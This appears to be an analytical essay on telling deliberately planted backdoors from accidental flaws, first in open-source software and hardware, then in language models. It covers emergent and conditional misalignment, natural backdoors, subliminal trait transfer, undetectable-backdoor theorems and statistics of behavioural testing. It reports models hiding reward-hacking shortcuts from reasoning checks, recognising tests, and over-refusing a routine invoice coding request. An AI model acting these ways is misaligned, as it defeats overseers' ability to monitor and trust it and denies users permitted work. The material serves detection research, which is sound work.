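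The outcome was less dramatic than the later uproar suggests. Jonathan Corbet's *An update on the UMN affair*, published on the Linux news site LWN (2021; quoted at length in destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*), lists five patches from two invented accounts. One was an ordinary bug fix sent from the wrong account by mistake. Another was meant to add a bug but was actually valid. The other three contained real bugs, and the maintainers accepted none of them, although the bugs weren't always the reason.

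The misjudgment came the following April, when another Minnesota researcher submitted a faulty patch under his own name. He explained that he had based his patches on the output of a new analysis tool he had written, and that the tool obviously wasn't very good. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) reports that the senior kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman didn't believe him. Kroah-Hartman called the work "intentional malicious behavior", prepared to remove 190 earlier changes from university addresses, and set aside 68 more for manual review. Another developer had looked at four of the researcher's accepted patches and concluded that three of them added security holes.

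The explanation was true. On April 22, the day after Edge's article, Kees Cook wrote for the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board that the vast majority of the university's patches seemed to have been in good faith. Developers re-examined them and found most acceptable. At the end of the month, Corbet counted 42 still due for removal. The board's final report found that none of the deliberately buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. The University of Minnesota accepted the findings in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), apart from an e-mail address that the board had missed.

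A week after the board's first statement, Kroah-Hartman was still writing that people at university addresses had submitted changes in "bad faith". When another developer asked in May whether the community owed the researchers an apology, Cook agreed that this wording was "sub-optimal" and should have separated intentional flaws from unintentional ones, but he left the apology to Kroah-Hartman to decide.

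The suspicion was understandable, since people at the same university had recently run a deceptive experiment. But the university address was a poor guide, because the deceptive patches had come from invented identities and the honest ones from real names. The code was no better. One reader, commenting under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), called the honest patches so bad that they were "indistinguishable from bad faith acting". Under Corbet's article, the kernel developer Al Viro (viro, 2021) asked another reader for evidence that a malicious plan gives a patch recognizable features.

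Wu and Lu's *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, which they withdrew after the affair, gives some reason to share his doubt. They found 138 catalogued kernel vulnerabilities that had entered through fixes of fewer than 30 lines. One had lasted five years. They regarded all 138 as unintentional, which is surely right for nearly all of them. Yet the vulnerabilities resembled deliberate sabotage closely enough that Wu and Lu used them as a model for it.

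### Accidents that would have suited a spy

In May 2008, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, announced that its copy of the encryption library OpenSSL had been producing predictable keys for well over a year. In 2006 a Debian developer, Kurt Roeckx, had disabled two lines of code because they triggered warnings from valgrind, the memory checker that later caused problems for the XZ attackers. One of the lines fed nearly all the unpredictable data into the random number generator. Without it, the generator's output depended mainly on the number that the operating system gives each running program, which had at most 32,768 values. An attacker could therefore calculate every possible key of a given type in advance.

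Judged by its effect, Roeckx's change would have been as good a piece of sabotage as the replaced point in Juniper's firewalls. It weakened encryption on a huge number of machines, and the keys looked normal. But he had written to an OpenSSL mailing list beforehand, identified the lines he proposed to disable, and admitted that he didn't know how this would affect the random numbers. An OpenSSL developer replied that he favored removing them if it helped with debugging.

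Asking the question would have been a strange risk for a saboteur, because it invited the people best able to spot the problem to look at the exact lines. A very bold saboteur might still have asked it to create an alibi. The valgrind warnings were also real, so the change had a legitimate reason that anyone could check.

Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was another flaw in OpenSSL. A feature called heartbeat let one computer send another a short message and ask for it back, to confirm that the connection was still open. The sender also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL didn't check. Someone who sent a few bytes and claimed to have sent 64 kilobytes would receive the rest from the server's memory, which might contain passwords or secret keys.

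When Heartbleed became public, the Snowden documents had appeared less than a year earlier, and many people suspected an intelligence agency of planting the flaw. Robin Seggelmann, the German programmer who wrote the feature, said that he had forgotten to check the length and that a reviewer had also missed the error. Bloomberg then reported, from unnamed sources, that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and had used it, which the agency denied. Even if Bloomberg was right, finding a flaw and keeping quiet about it is different from planting it. Nobody has published evidence that Seggelmann acted deliberately, and forgetting a length check is one of the most common errors in C. Under Thomas and Francillon's scheme, Heartbleed is therefore an accidental vulnerability, but only because there is no evidence that it was deliberate.

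In March 2025 the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced a "backdoor" in the ESP32, a cheap wireless chip made by the Chinese company Espressif, which had sold more than a billion of them. Tarlogic had found 29 undocumented commands, including some that could read and change the chip's memory. Other specialists objected that only software already running on the device, or something wired to it, could normally issue the commands. Within days Tarlogic replaced "backdoor" with "hidden feature". Espressif said that the commands were for testing, that nobody could trigger them by radio or over the internet, and that it would release an update to remove access to them.

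The four-part framework would have prevented this mistake. The commands existed and the manufacturer, Espressif, had kept them out of its documentation, but they gave no access to a new privileged state, because anyone able to use them already had control of the device. It was reasonable to criticize Espressif for that, and the commands could still help an intruder who had got in some other way. But many news reports presented the commands as a means of entry, when Tarlogic had shown only that they existed.

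### An Apple feature without an explanation

Nobody outside Apple has established the purpose of a hardware feature that attackers used against iPhones. In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered that someone had been spying on its employees' phones, and it named the campaign Operation Triangulation. The attackers combined several previously unknown flaws. In the final stages, they wrote to hardware addresses that Apple's own software didn't use and no public document described. This let them bypass a protection built into the chip to keep even an intruder with deep access from altering the most sensitive parts of memory.

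Kaspersky's researchers guessed that Apple's engineers or factory had used the feature for debugging or testing, or that Apple had included it by mistake. They couldn't explain how the attackers had learned to use it. Russia's security service, the FSB, had already accused Apple, without publishing evidence, of cooperating with the NSA. Apple replied that it had never worked with any government to build a backdoor into its products. It released a software update that blocked access to the addresses.

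It seemed especially suspicious that the hardware accepted data only if it came with a correct code, calculated by an unpublished method. This looked like a way to limit access to certain people, which is hard to explain innocently. Hector Martin, a programmer who had reverse-engineered Apple's chips to run Linux on them, argued that it was an ordinary error-correcting code, which memory hardware uses to detect damaged data. If he is right, the code fits a tool for testing memory and had nothing to do with restricting access.

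The attackers' knowledge of the feature is harder to explain. They might have stolen documents, had help from an insider, or found the addresses by trial and error. Any of these would explain how they came to use the feature without showing why Apple built it. The case remains unresolved because the evidence that could settle it, such as design documents and the engineers' correspondence, is inside Apple.

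### Huawei and the problem of bad code

A single flaw is easier to judge if the surrounding code is good. The UK government learned this from its unusually close inspection of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment manufacturer. From 2010, government-vetted staff at a center in Banbury that Huawei paid for examined the products the company sold to British network operators. An oversight board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on the center's work every year.

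The board's 2019 report harshly criticized Huawei's engineering. Inspectors had found that the software of one mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, some of them old and with known vulnerabilities. They also found hundreds of uses of functions that can overflow memory, although Huawei's own rules called for safer ones. The board concluded it could give only limited assurance that the UK could manage the long-term risks. But it also reported that the NCSC did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference.

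Parker had reached a similar view in Dark Reading years earlier, after researchers at a Las Vegas conference presented flaws in Huawei equipment. He doubted that anyone had planted them. He argued that large manufacturers review their code and often show parts of it to important customers, so a saboteur would want something subtler. This argument is sensible for a company with good reviewers, but a saboteur would have much less need for subtlety in code as untidy as the board described.

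The NCSC's judgment covered the defects that the inspectors had found. It couldn't exclude a planted flaw that they had missed, or one that they had found and mistaken for bad engineering. The inspectors also had trouble confirming that the source code they read was the code in the equipment, because Huawei's process for building its software didn't reliably produce the same result twice. Parker wrote that ordinary buyers, whose reviews are less thorough, cannot reasonably be expected to spot a well-made deniable flaw.

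His advice was to buy from local suppliers, which would not have helped Juniper's American customers. The UK barred Huawei from its 5G networks in July 2020. Ministers cited US sanctions, which had cut the company off from its usual chip suppliers and made its future products harder to vet, and did not claim to have found a backdoor.

Similarly, if a model writes insecure code for everyone, one insecure answer to a defense contractor is weak evidence of tampering.

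### Which details help to tell them apart?

A detail is evidence of tampering only if it is more common in planted flaws than in honest ones, and several details that people find suspicious don't meet that standard. Severity doesn't, because Debian's accident was at least as damaging as many deliberate backdoors, and the Minnesota project's attempt to add a bug produced a working fix. How elementary the error is doesn't matter much either, since saboteurs imitate elementary errors. Undocumented features turn up in ordinary test equipment as well as in backdoored routers. The fact that a spy agency benefited also proves little, because spies look for accidental flaws and use them.

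A denial is nearly useless as evidence, since guilty and innocent people both deny wrongdoing. The Minnesota researcher's denial was true, but it persuaded nobody. An investigator may be able to infer from the maker's nationality who would have a motive, but honest mistakes by a Chinese chip company and a German programmer attracted much the same suspicion.

Unusual activity in a project's history is somewhat more useful. In slides for a talk on detecting suspicious changes, Shree warned that "anomaly is not maliciousness" and recommended using such signals to decide where a person should look. A contributor who suddenly edits an unfamiliar part of a program may be an intruder or may have changed jobs.

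Better evidence comes from what people did before anyone suspected them. Roeckx's question to the mailing list supports his innocence because he asked it two years before the flaw became public. The invented names in the Minnesota experiment showed that someone was deceiving the maintainers, although one of the five patches was an honest fix. Code that is useful only to an attacker, such as a disguised password or a check for one person's private key, is also strong evidence of a planted flaw. The Apple case is a reason to be careful when judging such code, since an outsider may miss a legitimate use that an engineer would recognize.

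All these comparisons rest on the cases that came to light. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) observes that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to add backdoors to widely used open-source projects. A bugdoor that worked as intended would be in the records as an ordinary vulnerability, so nobody knows what proportion of apparent mistakes were deliberate.

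## How can a model turn harmful under certain conditions without anyone planting it?

A language model can acquire a harmful behavior that nobody wrote, even by mistake, because training strengthens whatever patterns help the model match its examples or raise its score, including patterns its developers never noticed. Researchers have documented several ways this happens, and some of the resulting behaviors look very much like backdoors.

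### From insecure code to bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, who include Betley, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

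Betley's team also trained models on two comparison datasets. One contained secure answers to the same requests, and models trained on it behaved well. The other contained the same insecure answers, but the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Those models also seemed to behave well, so the insecure code alone could not explain the change. The team suggested that the change depended on whether the assistant's conduct made sense without assuming malice.

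A popular explanation is that the bad examples shift the model toward a different persona, or general way of acting, and that a persona that slips security holes into code also gives bad advice. Dubiński and colleagues cite 2025 work that found features inside models corresponding to such a persona. The model's earlier training also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to partly predict how badly it would answer that question afterward. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad effects as an open question.

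Researchers also disagree about how easily the effect occurs. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes experiments that produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases.

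Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. In any case, the effect isn't automatic, so a developer who blames emergent misalignment for a real model's behavior should be able to identify the data that caused it.

A model that misbehaves everywhere is fairly easy to catch. Betley's version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions about 20% of the time. The figure rose to 65% when the researchers reworded the questions to evoke programming, so even the original effect was partly conditional on wording.

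### Remedies that leave a trigger behind

Dubiński and colleagues, who found that training on fish recipes led to bad answers about fishing trips, tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment. All three made the models look much better on standard questions, but each could leave behind misalignment that appeared only in contexts resembling the training.

The first remedy is dilution. The researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the result. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to standard questions were misaligned. But when they asked the same questions, none about programming, and told the model to answer in a template that looked like Python code, 25.0% of the answers were misaligned. With only 20% insecure code, the figure was still 22.3%, so heavy dilution barely helped when the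 template was present. GPT-4.1 did worse, with 43.3% of answers misaligned at 90% insecure code and 31.2% at 20%.

The second remedy is further training on good examples. After 10,000 of these, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. With the Python template, the rate was about ten times as high but still only 0.41%, and most of the misaligned answers were to two of the eight questions. The same paper describes a more worrying result from Anthropic. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on reinforcement learning tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but as much as 70% of it remained when the models acted as agents, carrying out tasks with tools.

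Inoculation prompting, the third remedy, adds an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the bad behavior expected. Researchers hope the model will associate the behavior with the instruction and behave normally without it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that called it a malicious assistant. Afterward, harmless instructions could bring the misalignment back, including one that described the model as direct and honest. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

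In another test, the training data included 90 questions with answers that fitted Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the resulting models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those examples. The researchers then trained new models with the instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of these rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often led them to claim to be Hitler.

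The results also varied greatly between training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. Given one instruction about role-playing, some of the models claimed to be Hitler 90% of the time and others never did. So if an investigator repeats a developer's training once and fails to reproduce a trigger, that doesn't show that someone planted it.

The dataset of insecure code for teaching, which had seemed harmless in 2025, also had a hidden effect. When Dubiński and colleagues presented the test questions as class material, GPT-4.1 models trained on the dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

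Their explanation is that a model can fit bad examples by changing its behavior either in general or only in similar contexts. The remedies remove most of the general change but may leave the contextual one. That remaining change works like a backdoor, although nobody chose the trigger, and a tester who hasn't seen the training data is unlikely to guess what the trigger is.

These experiments probably overstate the risk from inoculation in commercial models. Anthropic uses inoculation to train Claude and reports that it reduces emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Its models train on their own outputs and write out their reasoning, and both practices weakened the triggers in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. In one comparison, the misalignment rate under the original instruction was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers and 21.6% when it trained on another model's.

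### Unplanned conditions in released models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately trained on harmful examples. It shows that a model can turn harmful by accident, but not how often that happens. Matsuoka does not accept a laboratory poisoning experiment as evidence against a vendor, and the same caution should apply when a vendor cites a laboratory accident in its own defense.

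The evidence is better for milder accidents in commercial models, such as OpenAI's goblins. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, looked for others with an automated search that combined features of prompts and kept the combinations that produced the worst responses. When they asked Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it said this was incorrect and gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request involving vouchers and invoices, apparently because the financial terms made it look like fraud. Rewording the prompts made little difference, and most of these faults recurred in tens of percent of repeated attempts. However, the search was designed to find failures, so its results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

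Murray and colleagues traced the causes in Tülu 3, a model whose training data the Allen Institute for AI had published. Tülu 3 tended to answer very formal requests with unwanted computer code. The formal word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. About 250 training examples had trained it to reject false claims of the same form, such as the premise of a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. When the researchers retrained models with fewer of these examples, or with true claims added, the false denials became less common. This is good evidence that the examples caused the denials, and the researchers could obtain it only because the data was public.

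A very small part of the training data can cause unintended behavior. Tülu 3 learned who had made it from only 220 of roughly 940,000 examples, but it sometimes said its developers had made other companies' models too. Faults like these aren't sabotage, but they show how a customer's line of business could affect a model's response without anyone intending it. Training a model to avoid politically sensitive subjects might similarly affect the code it writes.

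### Natural backdoors

A natural backdoor is a trigger-like weakness in a model trained normally on clean data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, looked for such weaknesses in six models that analyze code, most of them small by current standards, across 44 combinations of model, task and intended error. They used a program to search for a variable name that, when inserted into many pieces of code, would push the model toward a chosen wrong answer.

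The results ranged from trivial to serious. When the models checked code for defects, the best triggers changed UniXcoder's classification in 62% of cases in one direction and 74% in the other, compared with 3% and 10% for CodeT5. When the models summarized code, triggers produced the intended error in about 1% to 22% of cases. By contrast, triggers planted in the defect detectors worked nearly every time.

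The likely cause was lopsided training data. For each word in the code, the researchers calculated the share of its occurrences that came with the target answer, x, and compared it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ across all words:

z = (x − μ) / σ

They treated a word as biased if z was greater than 3. In the two tasks they checked, every trigger they had found for CodeBERT contained at least one biased word, and removing that word weakened the trigger much more than removing another word. Changing the training settings made little difference. But biased words alone worked only slightly better than random ones, so the combination of words also mattered.

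Many of the triggers are odd strings that no programmer would write, so they are better evidence of what an attacker could exploit than of what users will encounter. Some are more ordinary, such as renaming a variable from "path" to "filename", which in one code search moved an insecure example from sixth to second place in the results. Finding a trigger with an optimized search doesn't show that someone planted it, because a clean model can have one too.

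### Traits in unrelated data

In the accidents described so far, the training data was visibly related to the behavior. Alex Cloud and colleagues found an exception in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then used them to fine-tune a "student", a copy of the model the teacher was made from. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterward. Misalignment could pass between models in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

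The mathematics helps explain why the shared origin matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change d. Let J describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in its weights, so that the two models' outputs differ by about Jd. In the simplest case, one small training step of size α toward the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by αJᵀJd. The overlap between that step and the original change is

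d · (αJᵀJd) = α|Jd|²

which can't be negative. The student's step therefore can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts were about. The argument gives no such guarantee if the two models started with different weights.

A developer who trains a model on another model's output could import a harmful trait that no reader would find in the data. If someone had tampered with the first model, the second developer might still be innocent. The trait can also come to depend on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues note that Cloud's team found more misalignment when prompts contained cues from the training data.

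### Shortcuts taken in silence

In reinforcement learning, a model may find shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task. Developers often read the model's written reasoning to catch this. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly been applied to the model's written reasoning during a training run, which made this check less reliable.

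The account comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google analyzed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. During the run, terms associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of the total, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which Google took as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

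In the software cases, a disguise was strong evidence of intent because a person had to create it. Google's run suggests that pressure on a model's reasoning can produce something similar without anyone designing it. So if a model's reasoning doesn't mention a harmful action, an investigator shouldn't treat the omission as proof that someone tried to hide the behavior.

### What an accident predicts

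Each accidental explanation makes predictions about when the behavior should appear and whom it should help.

| Accidental route | How wide is the trigger? | Do related cues work? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | None is needed | Cues from the training data increase the rate | Nobody in particular |
| Conditional misalignment | Usually a broad theme, format or kind of instruction | Often, sometimes even instructions with the opposite meaning | Nobody in particular; the harm extends to many subjects |
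| Unplanned patterns in fine-tuning data | A style, format or type of question | Usually, since rewording changes little | Nobody in particular |
| Natural backdoor | Often a specific combination of words | Partly; the biased word matters most | Nobody by design, but an attacker can exploit it |
| Subliminal learning | Depends on the teacher's trait | Depends on the teacher's trait | Anyone who benefited from the teacher's trait |
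| Training pressure on written reasoning | Any task where a shortcut pays | Yes, on tasks with similar scoring | The model gets a higher score |

A planted behavior could share all of these features. A saboteur can choose a broad topic as the trigger, and Matsuoka lists political and geographic contexts as plausible triggers. Related topics might then also trigger the behavior, because the model generalizes from the saboteur's examples as it would from accidental ones. A saboteur may also want to cause damage without any visible benefit. Someone could add a small harmful dataset and rely on emergent misalignment to make the model harmful more broadly, which would be the closest equivalent of a bugdoor.

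Conditional misalignment usually affects many subjects once the cue is present. If a model writes weaker code for US defense contractors, investigators can test for this by mentioning such a contractor and then asking for medical or financial advice. Bad answers would favor conditional misalignment. If only the code gets worse, conditional misalignment is less plausible and an accident is less likely, although an unplanned pattern in the coding data could still be responsible.

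Investigators can also test whether the behavior appears with similar customers. If the model accidentally associated the behavior with defense work, it should probably also appear with contractors from other countries or companies in related industries. A behavior that affects one company and none of its close competitors would be harder to explain as an accident, unless the training data happened to treat that company differently. It would be harder still to explain a long, arbitrary string that triggers the behavior nearly every time, or a model that regularly sends data to one particular outsider, although an agent might have learned even to do that in a practice environment.

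When a model's harmful behavior benefits a government or company, that benefit is weaker evidence of tampering than it seems, because training data can reflect the interests of the people who wrote or selected it. A model trained on one-sided text could learn to treat a government's critics worse, even if nobody intended it to.

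## What can behavioral testing of open weights prove?

Behavioral testing examines only a model's outputs on chosen inputs. With open weights, it can prove that a harmful behavior is real and show what the behavior depends on, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. It can't prove that a behavior is absent or show why a model has one.

### A fixed model that anyone can test again

When a company offers a model only through its own servers, it can change the model without telling anyone, so a critic who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different model. Downloaded weights stay the same. A tester can send the model one request thousands of times, change a single word, send it thousands more times, and publish everything others need to check the result.

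CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, took advantage of this when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the weights on cloud hardware with the developer's recommended settings, then reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on a science test. If the scores had differed, CAISI would have had reason to suspect its own setup. Anyone investigating tampering needs the same check, because a wrong setting can make a sound model write bad code.

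In another evaluation, CAISI questioned Kimi K2 Thinking, also a Chinese model, in Chinese and in English. Its answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English.

To interpret a difference between two conditions, a tester needs to know how much the results vary when nothing changes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) estimated this variation by comparing models' responses to identical copies of 120 harmless requests. The results differed by 0.14 percentage points on average and never by more than 0.83, which is one request in 120. But models answer nearly all harmless requests, so the variation is probably larger for requests they sometimes refuse.

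Harmless changes in wording can also alter the results. When the same researchers replaced a set of questions with neutral paraphrases, 13 of 36 models became significantly less accurate. So a tester who finds more security holes when the client is a US defense contractor should also try other clients that are about as unusual in a programming request, because the difference may have nothing to do with defense or the United States.

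Small differences take many requests to detect. Suppose a model writes insecure code in response to 20% of requests from ordinary clients and 24% of requests from defense contractors. A tester would need roughly 1,700 independent requests from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The requests would need to cover many programming tasks, because repeating one task 1,700 times only shows how the model handles that task.

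### How many clean results are enough?

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and the behavior never appears. If its true rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a behavior never appears in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand trials without the behavior therefore give an upper bound of 0.3%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 requests, a tester needs about 300,000 trials. After 100,000 trials, the chance of having missed it is still 37%.

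Running 300,000 trials on a downloaded model is feasible, but nobody will read all the answers, so a program has to grade them. If the harmful behavior occurs about three times in those trials and the program wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the three real cases will be mixed in with about 300 false alarms. For example, the dispute over an upload that a Qwen model attempted in October 2026 is partly about rarity.

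The bound also applies only to the kinds of input the tester sampled. Suppose all 300,000 trials were ordinary programming requests and none named a defense contractor. The model could still write insecure code every time a request did name one. A tester who thought to name a contractor could expose this behavior with a few dozen requests, so guessing the right condition matters more than running more trials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions, in a passage the company added a few days after publication, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

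### The strongest of many triggers

An investigator who doesn't know the trigger will try many, which makes false alarms more likely. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Someone who tests 20 irrelevant triggers by this standard has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" effect. If they report only that one, the finding will look solid to readers. Even when the effect is real, its measured size will probably be too large, because chance has usually inflated the largest of many measured effects.

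The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 triggers would have to meet a standard of 0.25%. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it can hide real effects when the list is long. More lenient corrections allow some false findings but are designed to keep them to a small share of those reported, typically 5%.

Nayan and colleagues used the lenient kind. They gave 35 models harmful requests in their original form and with four framings, such as a statement that the situation was real or that a grader would assess the response. That made 140 comparisons, of which about seven would look significant by chance if framing had no effect. After correction, 21 effects remained when a language model judged the answers, but only one remained when the researchers searched the same answers for keywords instead.

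The largest increase was in Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, which complied with harmful requests 30.1 percentage points more often when they were framed as hypothetical. Averaged over all 35 models, hypothetical framing changed compliance by only about 0.1 points. The Qwen2-7B increase was one of 140 results, and the researchers saw the same pattern in other models of similar size with light safety training. A report on Qwen2-7B alone could easily have made the increase look peculiar to a Chinese model.

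A correction works only if the investigator counts every comparison, including those that led nowhere. Readers can check this if the investigator preregisters the triggers, the number of trials and the scoring method, because they can then see what the final report left out. CAISI committed to its set of tests before it knew how DeepSeek V4 Pro would perform. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it looked about eight months behind. DeepSeek's choice of tests may not explain the whole difference, because CAISI also used unpublished tests that no developer could have prepared for.

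Investigators who don't know what to put on the list can explore freely with one set of data and confirm what they find with another. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* to find out which questions best revealed whether a model could tell tests from real conversations. For each model, they tried every combination of up to five questions from a pool of 20, or 21,699 combinations. The best of so many was bound to look good on the data used to choose it, so they chose it using a fifth of the conversations and, for four models, checked it on others. It still did better than an older set of questions for three of the four models, but about the same for GPT-5.4.

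With open weights, anyone who doubts a reported trigger, including the developer, can easily get fresh data by testing it on new requests.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

No list can include every possible trigger, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape any list a tester could feasibly work through. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays another company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loans. The classifier works well, but the dishonest company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the classifier reverses its decision.

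They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the models that the dishonest company produces from the ones that honest training would produce. Write h for an honestly trained model, h̃ for a backdoored one, and A for any test that answers 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The definition requires the difference

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

to be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as a security setting n (roughly, the length of the key) grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

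Their first theorem is about testers who can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. Given that assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that such testers can't detect.

The proof uses digital signatures, as the XZ backdoor did. The altered classifier checks whether part of its input is a valid signature. If it is, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the original classifier. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the key, so a tester who lacks the key will see only the original answers. Someone who inspects the weights may notice the signature check, which isn't hidden, but still couldn't work out an input that would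 trigger the backdoor.

The second theorem is closer to the situation of people who download open weights, because it covers testers who can see all the weights and the training data. But it applies to a much narrower class of models: networks with a single hidden layer, where the trainer draws the weights leading into that layer at random and never adjusts them. In the main version of the proof, the dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure exactly, except that the "random" weights contain a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every unit in the hidden layer, which reverses the decision.

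Telling these weights from truly random ones would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The theorem assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve these problems, even on a quantum computer. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar result for another type of single-layer network under a different assumption.

The second theorem doesn't apply to language models, because they have many layers and training adjusts the weights in all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes this limit and adds that a later extension to language models relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors that would remain undetectable even to a tester with unlimited computing power.

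Both 2022 theorems show that a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor, not that any particular model has one. If a backdoor is undetectable in this sense, a clean test result is almost as likely with it as without it. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a piece of evidence is under two explanations, is therefore about 1. An accuser can't cite clean results as evidence of a skillful attack, and a vendor can't cite them as evidence that a model is free of this kind of backdoor.

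The theorems also describe backdoors that need a secret key, which the suspected behavior of Qwen3-Coder does not.

Data poisoning also limits how an attacker can hide a trigger. The model learns the trigger from examples labeled to show which inputs should set off the behavior, and Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a trigger installed only through such labels can't have cryptographic protection. Poisoning can't install a trigger that is too hard to learn, and if training can learn the trigger from a given number of examples, an investigator with that many examples can run the same training and learn it too.

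Kaneko's experiments on four language models fit this. When the secret was learnable, the attacker's success and the investigator's reconstruction improved together, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the proof assumes that the investigator already has enough examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the behavior. It doesn't help anyone discover that a backdoor exists, and it doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly.

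### When a model can tell that it is a test

Test results are a guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

Li and colleagues measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Their score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest closed model from each company outscored its predecessors. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

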